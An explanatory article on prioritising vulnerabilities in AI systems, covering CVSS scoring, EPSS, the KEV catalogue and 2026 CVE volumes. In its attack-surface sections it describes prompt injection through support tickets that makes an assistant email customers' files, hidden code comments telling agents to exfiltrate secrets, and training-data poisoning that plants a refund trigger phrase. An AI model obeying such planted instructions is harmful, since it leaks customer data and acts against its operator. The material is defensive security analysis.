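# Prioritising security work on AI systems when severity and likelihood disagree

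## Severity, threat and risk in an AI system

Vulnerability prioritisation means deciding which security weaknesses to deal with first when an organisation knows of more than it can fix. Most of its methods were developed for ordinary software such as web servers, browsers and operating systems. They rely on a public register that gives each known flaw in a product an identifier, called a CVE, and on scores that various bodies assign to those identifiers. An AI system consists of a model and the software, data, tools, credentials and people through which a company uses it. Much of that is ordinary software, so these methods apply to it. But an AI system also has weaknesses that the register hardly covers, and the ones that would do the most damage are often not the ones attackers are most likely to exploit.

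### The basic terms

A mail-order company, for example, might have a support assistant on its website. A customer's question goes to a model gateway, a program that holds the company's access keys for a commercial language model and passes requests on to it. Another component searches a document store of manuals, refund rules and old support tickets, and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. The model writes a reply and can send it in the company's name through an email tool. The assistant is an agent because it acts through a tool with some independence from its user.

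A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could use to make a system do what its owner forbids. This assistant has at least two. A bug in the gateway's administration page could let a stranger run commands on the machine. The model is also vulnerable to what security researchers call prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. When a retrieved ticket contains an instruction to email a customer's file to an outside address, the model sometimes sends the file.

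A *threat* is an actor or event that could exploit a vulnerability, along with its means and motives. It might be a gang that scans the internet for gateways and resells the keys, or a customer who wants a refund that the rules don't allow. The gang and any bug in this company's gateway exist independently of each other.

*Severity* is how technically serious exploitation would be, whether or not anyone attempts it. The gateway bug is severe because anyone who can run commands on the gateway can read every key and conversation. The usual measure is CVSS, a score from 0 to 10. *Likelihood of exploitation* is the probability that someone exploits the vulnerability within a stated period. A 2% chance each month, if the months are independent, comes to 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%, over a year, so two teams that both say "two per cent" may differ by a factor of about ten if one means per month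 and the other per year. EPSS publishes estimates of the probability of exploitation over the next 30 days, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes the KEV catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used.

Likelihood depends heavily on *exposure*, which means who, if anyone, can reach the vulnerable part of the system. An administration page open to the whole internet is more exposed than one that only three engineers can load. *Risk* combines how likely a harmful event is with how much the organisation would lose from it. *Remediation* means removing the vulnerability, usually with a patch. *Mitigation* means any measure that lowers the likelihood or the loss, including remediation. An organisation that doesn't have a patch yet can still mitigate the risk by blocking outside access to the page.

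People who disagree about priorities are choosing between ranking by severity alone and ranking by likelihood and loss together. They often describe this as a choice between "high-severity vulnerabilities" and "high-risk threats", which is a poor description because risk already includes loss. A high-risk threat is likely to act and would do serious harm, so it would be odd to rank it below a flaw that is merely severe.

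Professionals also use these words loosely. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes an analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which calls a vulnerability "high-risk" if exploiting it would have a notable, direct impact, work reliably and on a wide scale, and meet no major obstacle. This definition covers the flaw and how easily it can be exploited, but not who runs the software or what they could lose, so it is closer to severity than to risk. The same gateway bug, with the same severity, could make customers lose trust in the mail-order company if exploited on the live machine, but do no harm on a test machine that holds no keys.

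### Expected loss

The simplest way to combine likelihood and loss is to multiply them. If *p* is the probability of a harmful event within a period and *L* is the loss if it happens, the expected loss for that period is *p* × *L*. With invented figures for the assistant over one year, and an administration page that only office staff can reach:

- Gateway bug (severe): 0.005 × $2,000,000 = $10,000
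- Prompt injection through tickets (moderate): 0.4 × $60,000 = $24,000

The less severe flaw carries more than twice the risk. The order reverses if the gateway bug's probability exceeds 1.2%, and few teams can estimate precisely enough to tell 0.5% from 1.5%. If an engineer opens the page to the internet, the gateway bug probably moves to the top of the list.

Mitigations can reduce either the probability *p* or the loss *L*. A patch brings *p* close to zero, while a spending limit on the access keys reduces *L* without changing *p*. Expected loss also assumes that a one-in-two-hundred chance of losing two million dollars is no worse than a certain loss of ten thousand. That is reasonable for a company that would survive the larger loss, but expected loss understates the problem for one that wouldn't.

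### Where attackers get in

There are four places to attack an AI system: the ordinary software around the model, the model's inputs, its training data and its weights.

The software surrounding the model will be familiar to a conventional security team. Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 28 known exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026. The affected products included model-building tools, gateways, agents and workflow automation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The Next Web describes an attack on the workflow tool Langflow that did not require tricking a model. Attackers chained two flaws to get in, collected credentials that were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners, and tried to move on to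 other machines.

Flaws of this sort normally receive CVEs, and vendors normally patch them. Hosted services are an exception. Google's researchers point out in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that large cloud providers routinely fix flaws in their live services without requesting a CVE. If the mail-order company rents its gateway, it has no patch to install and may never learn that the flaw existed.

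The model's inputs include everything it reads, not just what the customer types. Google Cloud advises teams to treat code as untrusted when they use agents to search it for flaws, because an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or a third-party component. Such instructions might tell the agent to ignore vulnerabilities or to send out environment variables, which often contain passwords. A jailbreak is also an input, one that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. CVEs cover only some of the weaknesses involved. If a product sends email on an injected instruction without any check, the missing check may get a CVE and a patch. There is no patch for the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, and defences against prompt injection reduce the risk without removing that weakness.

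An attack on the training data changes the model itself. If the company trains its assistant further on old tickets, anyone who can file a ticket can add to the training data, and an attacker could over time plant examples that teach the model to approve a refund whenever a certain phrase appears. This is easy to confuse with a malicious ticket in the document store, but it needs a different fix. Deleting a ticket from the store ends its influence, but deleting it from the training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it until someone retrains the model or goes back to an earlier version. Poisoned training data does not normally get a CVE.

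A model's weights are the learned numbers that constitute it, so anyone who copies them has the model. An attacker may want to steal the weights or replace them with an altered set. Theft of a commercial model's weights is mainly its developer's problem, but a company that runs its own model has to protect the weights itself, and they may contain traces of customers' tickets. The storage server flaw that lets a thief in may well have a CVE and a patch, but the theft itself has no CVE, and patching the server afterwards does not recover the stolen copy.

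Severity and likelihood can combine in four ways, and AI systems supply examples of each:

| Severity | Likelihood | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A gateway open to the internet has a bug that lets strangers run commands, and working attack code is public |
| High | Low | An intruder copies the weights of a proprietary model from a closely guarded cluster |
| Low to moderate | High | Customers hide instructions in tickets, and the assistant sends replies it should not |
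| Low | Low | A logged-in administrator can make the gateway reveal its version number |

The order of the first and last rows is uncontroversial, but ranking by severity and ranking by likelihood put the middle two in opposite orders. A weakness can also change rows. Once the company takes the gateway off the internet, the same bug is just as severe but much less likely to cause trouble.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

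These distinctions matter most when a team has more weaknesses than it has time to fix. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, forecast a median of 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). FIRST later raised its forecast to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) projected nearly the same total, 65,632, from records up to the end of April. It reports that CVEs were running 46% above forecast, but the forecast it uses is a model's estimate of 43,757 for the year. Its revised total is only about 10% above FIRST's February median.

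Even the revised forecast of 66,000 was far too low. CISA had counted more than 67,000 CVEs by late September, as Greig reports, and the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. With six weeks of the year left, that was about 50% above the revised forecast, though still inside the interval that FIRST gave in February.

Some of the growth in CVEs comes from changes in how flaws are recorded. Gamblin found that GitHub, which issues CVEs for open-source software, went from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026, largely by giving identifiers to flaws it had already described elsewhere. GitHub's increase accounted for more than half of the year's growth at that point, and he estimated that AI had found under 1% of the total. By July, however, vendors' own figures had risen sharply. Oracle's monthly update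 contained 1,449 fixes, compared with 309 a year before, and a Chrome update contained 433, compared with 11. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) attributes the surge to AI models. The exact share of flaws found by AI is unknown because CVE records have no standard way to indicate that an AI tool found the flaw.

The best-documented stream of such findings comes from Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gives partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws and also scans open-source software itself. By early November Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) could trace only 217 marked as fixed, 442 CVEs, and two flaws that attackers had exploited. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) partly disagrees with this reading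 because only the open-source work is visible from outside, so the count omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, received 45 reports, and 19 of the 34 he had analysed were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic also has trouble keeping up, and by October had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. People still have to check the findings and write the fixes, and there are not many more people doing this work than before.

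Urgent work has grown far less than the total number of disclosures. FIRST's researchers separate out the few flaws that attackers are using or will probably use soon, and Help Net Security reports that the burden of patching them stays flat. It also reports that their share of all CVEs is holding steady, but a steady share of a growing total means a growing number of flaws. Gamblin applies a stricter test, calling a CVE actionable if it is in the KEV catalogue or has an EPSS probability above 10%. For May to December, he forecast 47 actionable CVEs among 7,773 issued by GitHub and 22 among 3,027 issued by VulnCheck. He tested only those two issuers, and most of what they added was low-severity notices about open-source components, so his result is weak evidence about browsers or databases.

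Counts of actual exploitation give a mixed picture. The KEV catalogue showed no rise by July, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that about 200 CVEs came under attack within 31 days in the first half of the year, a steady level. Google's researchers, however, saw the monthly average rise about 70%, from 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 to 18 in January to August 2026. Exploitation was therefore roughly flat in the spring, but it is doubtful that this held through the summer. Attackers still use only a small share of known flaws. By Google's count, reported in ITPro, they had used 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. VulnCheck's rate for AI-found flaws is higher, at 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, and close to its rate for all flaws. The two firms' figures probably differ more because of what each accepts as exploitation than because of who found the flaws. Zero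 Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such counts, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which inflates only the number published.

The exceptions are still urgent even when the rate is low. Anthropic's scanner found a critical flaw in the installer of Drupal, a program for running websites, and attackers exploited it in November. CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it (Kovacs, 2026, *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*). A team that works through its list in order of arrival, or by severity alone, may not reach such a flaw in three days. The mail-order company's list also includes problems that are not CVEs. The gateway bug will probably have an identifier, a score and a patch, but the ticket that makes the assistant email a customer's file has none of these, and the same few engineers have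 to deal with both.

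## How a severity score is calculated

A CVE usually comes with a CVSS Base score. An analyst at the vendor, or at a public database such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and a calculator turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit that produces the CVE forecasts, owns and publishes CVSS. Version 3.1 uses a formula short enough to work through by hand. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, replaces most of that formula with a table of scores based on experts' rankings.

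### Working out a 9.8

Langflow, the workflow tool mentioned earlier, had a flaw with the identifier CVE-2025-3248. Versions before 1.3.0 offered a web address for checking snippets of Python code, and anyone who could reach it could make the server run code of their choosing without logging in. Attackers have since exploited it. The flaw's *vector*, the string that records the analyst's answers, begins with AV:N, meaning that the attack vector is the network, and gives the other answers in the same abbreviated form. In the v3.1 specification, FIRST gives nearly every answer a numerical weight:

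| Metric | Question | Langflow | Weight | Lowest weight available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From where can the attacker strike? | Network | 0.85 | 0.20 (physical access) |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control? | Low | 0.77 | 0.44 (it does) |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 | 0.27 (administrator) |
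| User Interaction (UI) | Must somebody else do something? | None | 0.85 | 0.62 (yes) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much can the attacker read? | High | 0.56 | 0 (nothing) |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 | 0 (nothing) |
| Availability (A) | How far can the attacker shut the system down? | High | 0.56 | 0 (not at all) |

The remaining metric, Scope (S), records whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that one security authority controls. Here it is Unchanged, which determines the version of the formula to use.

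The first four weights give the exploitability sub-score:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The next three give the impact sub-score. The formula multiplies together what is left of confidentiality, integrity and availability after the attack, then subtracts the result from 1:

- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The total is 9.76, and CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the flaw scores 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low. If the analyst had marked Scope as Changed, a different impact formula and a multiplier of 1.08 would have raised the total above 10, and CVSS would have capped the score at 10.

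The constants 8.22 and 6.42 come from fitting the formula to human judgements of severity, not from measurement. The CVSS Special Interest Group (SIG), the FIRST committee that maintains the system, sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those levels. They accepted errors of up to 0.5, so a combination the committee considered High could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

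Changing the answers shows how they affect the score. Langflow's score would fall to 8.8 if an attacker needed an ordinary login, and to 7.2 if the attacker needed administrator rights. It would be 7.5 if the flaw let an attacker without a login read everything but change nothing. Impact can contribute up to 5.9 points and exploitability only 3.9, so a destructive flaw still gets a substantial score however hard it is to exploit. A flaw that gives the attacker full control scores 6.0 even if exploiting it requires physical access, unusual conditions, administrator rights and a user's cooperation.

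### Exploitability means ease of attack

In CVSS, "exploitability" describes how easy an attack is for someone who has decided to make it, not how likely an attack is. Langflow's 3.9 is the maximum for that sub-score, not a probability. Analysts must assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. If the attack works only with a particular setting switched on, they must also assume it is on.

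A flaw that is just as easy to exploit in a program with a dozen users would therefore get the same 3.9, although hardly anyone would bother to attack it. Only the Attack Vector metric takes any account of likelihood. FIRST justifies it partly by the larger number of people who could attack across a network, but that number is a guess and doesn't reflect what they would gain.

### What version 4.0 changed

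Version 4.0 has eleven Base metrics instead of eight. It splits Attack Complexity in two. Attack Complexity itself now covers only defences that the attacker must get around, such as the random arrangement of a program's memory. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that aren't security defences, such as a race condition, where the attacker has to act at exactly the right moment. User Interaction now distinguishes a victim who only opens a page from one who clicks through a warning. Analysts no longer rate Scope, and instead rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other affected systems.

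Version 4.0 changed the scoring method more than the questions. Counting the optional metrics, there are about 15 million possible vectors, far more than a committee of volunteers could rank. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the SIG instead sorted the vectors into 270 classes, one for each combination of levels across five aspects: how the attacker gets in (three levels), what obstacles the attacker faces (two), the damage to the vulnerable system weighted by how much its owner needs it (five), the damage to other systems (three), and how far attack methods have developed (three).

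Experts then compared classes in pairs and judged which was worse. The SIG ranked the classes using Elo, the chess rating method, with each comparison counted as a game. To set the borders between Low, Medium, High and Critical, it asked its 30-odd members to mark them on the ranking. Five did, and the SIG averaged their answers. It then fitted the classes into the scores available within each rating. A vector gets its class's score, minus a small deduction if it is less severe than the worst vector in that class.

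A v4.0 score therefore ranks a flaw by severity relative to other flaws. The gap in Elo points between two classes predicts how often an expert would call one worse than the other, but it does not measure how much worse. A score of 8 does not mean that a flaw is twice as bad as one that scores 4.

### Adding threats and surroundings

The Base score assumes the worst about everything that the vendor cannot know. CVSS leaves it to whoever runs the software to correct those assumptions with two optional groups of metrics. The Threat group in v4.0 consists of one metric, Exploit Maturity, with three values:

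- *Attacked*: someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or a tool that simplifies attacks exists.
- *Proof of concept*: demonstration code is public, but there are no known attacks or tools of that kind.
- *Unreported*: none of these is known.

If nobody fills in the Exploit Maturity metric, the calculator uses Attacked. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, first published in January 2026, puts the share of CVEs with known exploits at three to five per cent, so the default is wrong for nearly all of them.

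The Environmental group lets an organisation replace any Base answer with one that fits its own installation, and state how much it needs the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The guide's example is screens that show a cafeteria's menu. All three needs are low because the data are public and staff can ask what is being served if the screens fail. The mail-order company's test machine, which holds no keys, would be rated similarly.

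A score of 7.3 alone doesn't show which metrics went into it, so FIRST asks people to label their scores. CVSS-B uses only the Base metrics, CVSS-BT adds Threat, CVSS-BE adds Environmental, and CVSS-BTE uses all three. Vendors and NVD normally publish only CVSS-B.

The guide works through an example that happens to suit Langflow. If an analyst carries the Langflow answers over to v4.0, with no special attack requirements and no damage to other systems, the result is exactly the vector that the guide starts from, and it scores 9.3. The guide then adds one circumstance after another:

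| Circumstance added | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Base score) | 9.3 |
| A firewall keeps out everyone beyond the internal network | 8.7 |
| An intrusion prevention system recognises the attack | 7.7 |
| The system runs only some of the time | 7.7 |
| Only administrators can get to it | 7.3 |
| A user must take a deliberate step for the attack to work | 5.4 |
| Nobody has reported an attack or published attack code | 2.0 |

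(The guide drops the part-time running from the last two calculations, where it would again make no difference.)

The steps are uneven because of the classes. Running part-time doesn't change the score because the intrusion prevention system has already put the flaw in the lower of the two levels for obstacles. Requiring a deliberate step by a user lowers the score by 1.9 points because "no user needed" was the only one of the three answers about getting in that still had its most severe value. Without that value, the vector drops to the bottom level.

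The threat metric alone accounts for the fall from 5.4 to 2.0. Proof-of-concept code has a milder effect, lowering the 7.3 to 6.4. Version 3.1 gave information about exploits much less weight. Under its formula, Langflow's 9.8 would fall only to 9.0, which is still Critical, even if no exploit code existed.

Using the firewall to block the whole internet from the mail-order company's administration page would rule out most potential attackers, but it lowers this score by only 0.6. A team that wants exposure to count heavily has to consider it separately. The score of 2.0 also needs watching, because it would return to 5.4 on the day someone reported an attack. Each reduction depends on a defence that may not work as described, so the CVSS SIG recommends testing defences before lowering a score because of them.

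### Severity and risk

FIRST warns in its CVSS user guide that Base scores "should not be used alone to assess risk". It describes a full CVSS-BTE score as "much closer" to risk when an organisation fills in the other metrics comprehensively.

A CVSS-BTE score comes closer to the expected loss, *p* × *L*, but still cannot stand in for it. Exploit Maturity reflects what people know about attacks so far and does not give the probability of one in the next month or year. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) places monetary losses, the number of customers affected, regulation and reputation outside the system's scope. An analyst can use the Environmental metrics to mark the gateway's keys as highly confidential, but not to distinguish keys with a $500 spending limit from keys with none.

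### How far assessors agree

A severity score also depends on who fills in the answers, and the right answers can't be looked up. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, examined the accuracy of the Base score equations. It noted that no ground truth for severity has been available, so it compared the equations with the opinions of the experts who maintain them. Good agreement shows that the formula reproduces those experts' judgement, but not that they are right or that an analyst elsewhere would choose the same answers.

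People often apply CVSS inconsistently. Wunder and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated certain metrics inconsistently, even for widespread types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% changed their severity ratings for vulnerabilities from the main study. Most participants knew about these problems and still thought CVSS useful. Even specialists make mistakes. One example in the CVSS SIG's guide is captioned as having no reported exploits, but its vector records proof-of-concept code.

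Language models now rate severity too. Anthropic had contractors review 198 of Claude Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity level in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. These results are hard to compare with the survey's, which look much worse, because agreeing on a broad level is easier than agreeing on every metric, and a reviewer who has just read a report that calls a flaw critical is not judging it independently. A severity rating is also of little use if the flaw isn't real, as with many of the Glasswing reports that cURL received.

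### Why teams still use severity scores

Severity scores still have advantages that are hard to replace. An analyst can produce one on the day of disclosure, from the flaw alone, before any attack has left evidence. The score doesn't depend on a threat-intelligence firm watching the right networks, which matters for little-used products and for flaws that attackers exploit quietly. The method is also public and the same for every vendor. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it, so a reader who doubts a 9.8 can check which answers produced it.

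The vector is often more useful than the number. A team that has just installed a model gateway can search for AV:N, PR:N and UI:N to find every flaw that a stranger could exploit over the network without a login or anyone's help. The mail-order company can do this for its gateway and document store, but not for the ticket that hijacks its assistant, because CVSS suits flaws in software products better than a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it processes.

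Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, however. The same answers about the Langflow flaw give 9.8 in one version and 9.3 in the other, and NVD labels everything from 7.0 to 10.0 High under the older version 2.0, which has no Critical rating. There are also only 101 possible scores, so many flaws share the same score, and a team with fifty flaws at 9.8 needs another way to choose among them.

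## How the chance of exploitation is estimated

A team with fifty flaws that each have a severity score of 9.8 can start with the ones attackers are likely to use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) and CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue are two public sources that help identify them.

### What EPSS predicts

Each day, FIRST publishes an EPSS score between 0 and 1 for every CVE. The score is the estimated probability that someone will observe exploitation activity in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3 of the model. It counts any recorded attempt as exploitation, even if the attempt fails or the target doesn't have the flaw.

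An EPSS score of 0.9 for the gateway bug means that sensors somewhere in the world will very probably record an attempt to exploit it within a month. The chance that anyone attacks this company's gateway may be far lower, especially if only office staff can reach it, and the chance of a successful attack is lower still. A team therefore needs to adjust an EPSS score for exposure and defences before using it as the *p* in *p* × *L*.

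### How the model works

Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise supplied the evidence of exploitation for version 3. They run honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers, and detection systems that compare network traffic with the signatures of known attacks. From July 2016 to December 2022 they recorded attacks on 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of those published.

The model also needs facts that might predict such attacks. Version 3 uses 1,477 variables for each CVE:

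| Information | Variables | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected product | 1,096 | NVD |
| Type of weakness | 188 | NVD |
| Keywords in the description | 147 | CVE list |
| References to advisories, patches and so on | 17 | CVE list and NVD |
| CVSS metrics | 15 | NVD |
| Presence in attack and scanning tools | 4 | Four such tools |
| Public exploit code | 3 | Exploit-DB, GitHub, Metasploit |
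| Presence on lists of notable flaws | 3 | KEV and two others |
| Mentions on social media | 3 | Twitter |
| Age of the CVE | 1 | CVE list |

Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data from November 2021 to October 2022. They used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds a series of flowcharts of questions, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. One question might be whether a CVE has public exploit code, and the next might be about the vendor. They then scored every CVE using the information available on 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with the attacks that sensors recorded over the next 30 days.

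CVEs that scored at least 0.36 made up 3.5% of the total. Attackers exploited 78.5% of them that month, a share the researchers call efficiency. These CVEs accounted for 67.8% of all the CVEs attackers exploited that month, a share the researchers call coverage. The 0.36 threshold gave the best balance between the two on that same month's data, so these figures slightly overstate how well it works.

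Calculating expected loss requires probabilities that match what happens, not just a good ranking. About one in ten CVEs with a score of 0.1, for example, should come under attack. Version 3 followed this pattern closely. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Attackers leave most flaws alone, so even a simple forecast does well on this measure, and giving every CVE the average probability, about 4%, would have scored roughly 0.04.

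FIRST began publishing the current version of EPSS, the fifth, on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that builds the model, reports that it scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A random guess would have scored about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Version 3 scored 0.78 in 2022 on what appears to be the same measure, but attackers were then using a larger share of known CVEs, about 4% rather than 2.5%, which makes a high score easier to reach. These are the builders' own figures, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or code.

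### Probability and percentile

FIRST also publishes a percentile, which is the proportion of CVEs whose probability is the same or lower. A CVE's percentile can be much higher than its probability because most probabilities are low. According to a summary of FIRST's figures by Minimus, a software vendor, a probability of 25% puts a CVE in the 95th percentile, and 50% puts it in the 98th.

A team that mistakes the percentile for the probability will overstate its risk. If the loss from exploitation is $60,000 and, for simplicity, the worldwide probability applies to the team's own system, a probability of 0.25 gives an expected loss of $15,000. Using the percentile, 0.95, gives $57,000. A CVE's percentile can also change when its probability hasn't, because other CVEs' scores have changed. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applying EPSS to your environment* notes that the CVEs in one organisation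 are only a subset of published CVEs. A flaw in the 95th percentile worldwide could be in the middle of that organisation's list.

### From 30 days to a year

Budgets usually cover a year, so people convert the 30-day probability with this formula:

- P(year) = 1 − (1 − P(30 days))^(365/30)

A score of 2%, like the monthly 2% in the earlier example, comes to about 22% over a year if it stays constant and the periods are independent. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, use the formula to compare scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers struck in 2015. They call their assumption of a constant score naive.

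Scores can change a great deal within weeks. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a CVE published on 19 December 2025 that scored 0.035 after a week and 0.638 after 30 days. The formula turns the first score into a 35% chance of exploitation within a year and the second into near-certainty. Hellsten and colleagues also cite Tan and others, who followed EPSS for 360 days and found that rises were more than three times as likely as falls.

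The periods aren't independent either. If 100 flaws each score 2% every month and attackers pick two at random each month, they will have used about 22 of the flaws by the end of the year, but if they keep using the same two, the total is still two. Real attackers often reuse the same flaws. Jacobs and colleagues' partners saw attacks on almost 8,000 CVEs in December 2022, compared with 12,243 over the full six and a half years. EPSS gives many of the repeatedly attacked flaws high scores, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Repetition makes the annual figure too high and rising scores make it too low, so it is only a rough guide.

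### The KEV catalogue

CISA started the KEV catalogue in November 2021. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025), an entry requires clear evidence that attackers have exploited the flaw and clear guidance on how to fix or contain it. Demonstration code alone is not enough evidence. The catalogue exists to give US federal agencies deadlines for repairs, but anyone can use it.

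These strict conditions make the catalogue trustworthy but incomplete. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 CVEs in it, compared with 4,599 in a wider list that VulnCheck maintains. The gap with sensor data is much larger. In December 2022, the catalogue contained only 5.9% of the CVEs that Jacobs and colleagues' partners saw under attack. Part of that gap comes from the definition of exploitation, since sensors also count failed attempts on machines that don't have the flaw. But the catalogue also misses flaws that attackers use quietly against a few targets, and flaws that nobody has guidance for yet.

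Entries also come late, because CISA can list a flaw only after someone has noticed and confirmed an attack. The listing date therefore doesn't show when exploitation began, and it partly reflects CISA's working days. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* found only one CVE in its data that CISA had added on a Sunday.

### Estimating past exploitation

Because the catalogue is incomplete, a team may want to know how likely it is that attackers have already used a flaw that isn't in it. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from NIST, propose a formula that accumulates a CVE's past EPSS scores. In its basic form it is:

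- LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each *p* is the EPSS score at the start of one 30-day window since the CVE's publication. A flaw that scored 2%, 5% and 30% in three successive windows has an estimated chance of exploitation of 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 35%. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits* describes a second version of the formula, which divides each day's score by 30 and accumulates the daily figures. This version picks up changes within a window but takes more computing.

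Adding the results for many CVEs gives an estimate of how many of them attackers have exploited, and therefore of how many are missing from a KEV list. The result is less dependable for a single flaw, because the formula contains no new evidence of attacks and treats the windows as independent, which they aren't. If a flaw's score stayed at 1% for a year while a spy agency used it every day, the formula would give only about an 11% chance that it had been exploited. Mell and Spring acknowledge that some EPSS values are known to be inaccurate and that measuring their formula's performance will require help from industry. Until someone measures it, a high result is a reason to search old logs for signs of an attack, but a low result is only weak evidence that a flaw hasn't been exploited.

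### Low and missing scores

EPSS often gives little warning of the flaws that later enter the KEV catalogue. Koscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, found that only 19.9% of the flaws they checked had scored above 0.5 before they were listed, and more than 22% had no score beforehand. They used monthly snapshots, so they may have missed some brief peaks. Martinuz and Ceravolo found the same weakness in newer data, using a lower threshold. Of 40 CVEs from 2025 that entered the catalogue between 31 and 210 days after publication, only 16 were in the top 5% of EPSS scores on day 30. For the first quarter of 2026, the figure was 3 of 11.

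The scores are missing largely because of timing. By Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts, 132 of the CVEs published between mid-March and December 2025 entered the catalogue within 210 days, 70 of them within the first week. Attacks on many of these flaws probably began before the CVE existed, when EPSS had nothing to score.

EPSS forecasts exploitation rather than detecting it, so low scores for flaws that are later exploited don't show that the forecasts are wrong. If 10,000 CVEs each have a 1% chance of exploitation, attackers should exploit about 100 of them, all with low scores. A threshold of 0.5 is also very high, since only about 2% of CVEs reach it. But a team that ignores everything below 0.5 will miss most of the flaws that end up in the KEV catalogue. Once there is good evidence that attackers are using a flaw, a forecast of whether they will is no reason to delay. A team should treat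 a flaw in the KEV catalogue as exploited, whatever its EPSS score.

The reply also leaves open whether EPSS is well calibrated for attacks that its sensors rarely detect. Jacobs and colleagues say that the sensors mostly sit where company networks meet the internet, and that they detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature. They are poorly placed to detect attacks on industrial equipment, for example. Hellsten and colleagues instead say that devices in power substations score very low because criminals can't easily make money from them. A low score alone doesn't show whether attackers ignore these devices or the sensors miss the attacks.

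### What is missing for AI systems

A prompt injection flaw without a CVE has no EPSS score and cannot enter the KEV catalogue. The first version of EPSS was a formula with 16 inputs that a team could run in a spreadsheet, even for an unpublished flaw. In version 2, the developers replaced it with a more accurate model that they run centrally, so teams can no longer score unpublished flaws themselves.

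An injection flaw with a CVE may still get a misleadingly low score. A malicious support ticket, for example, is ordinary text sent through a web form, usually over an encrypted connection. An attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways, so a network sensor has no fixed pattern to recognise.

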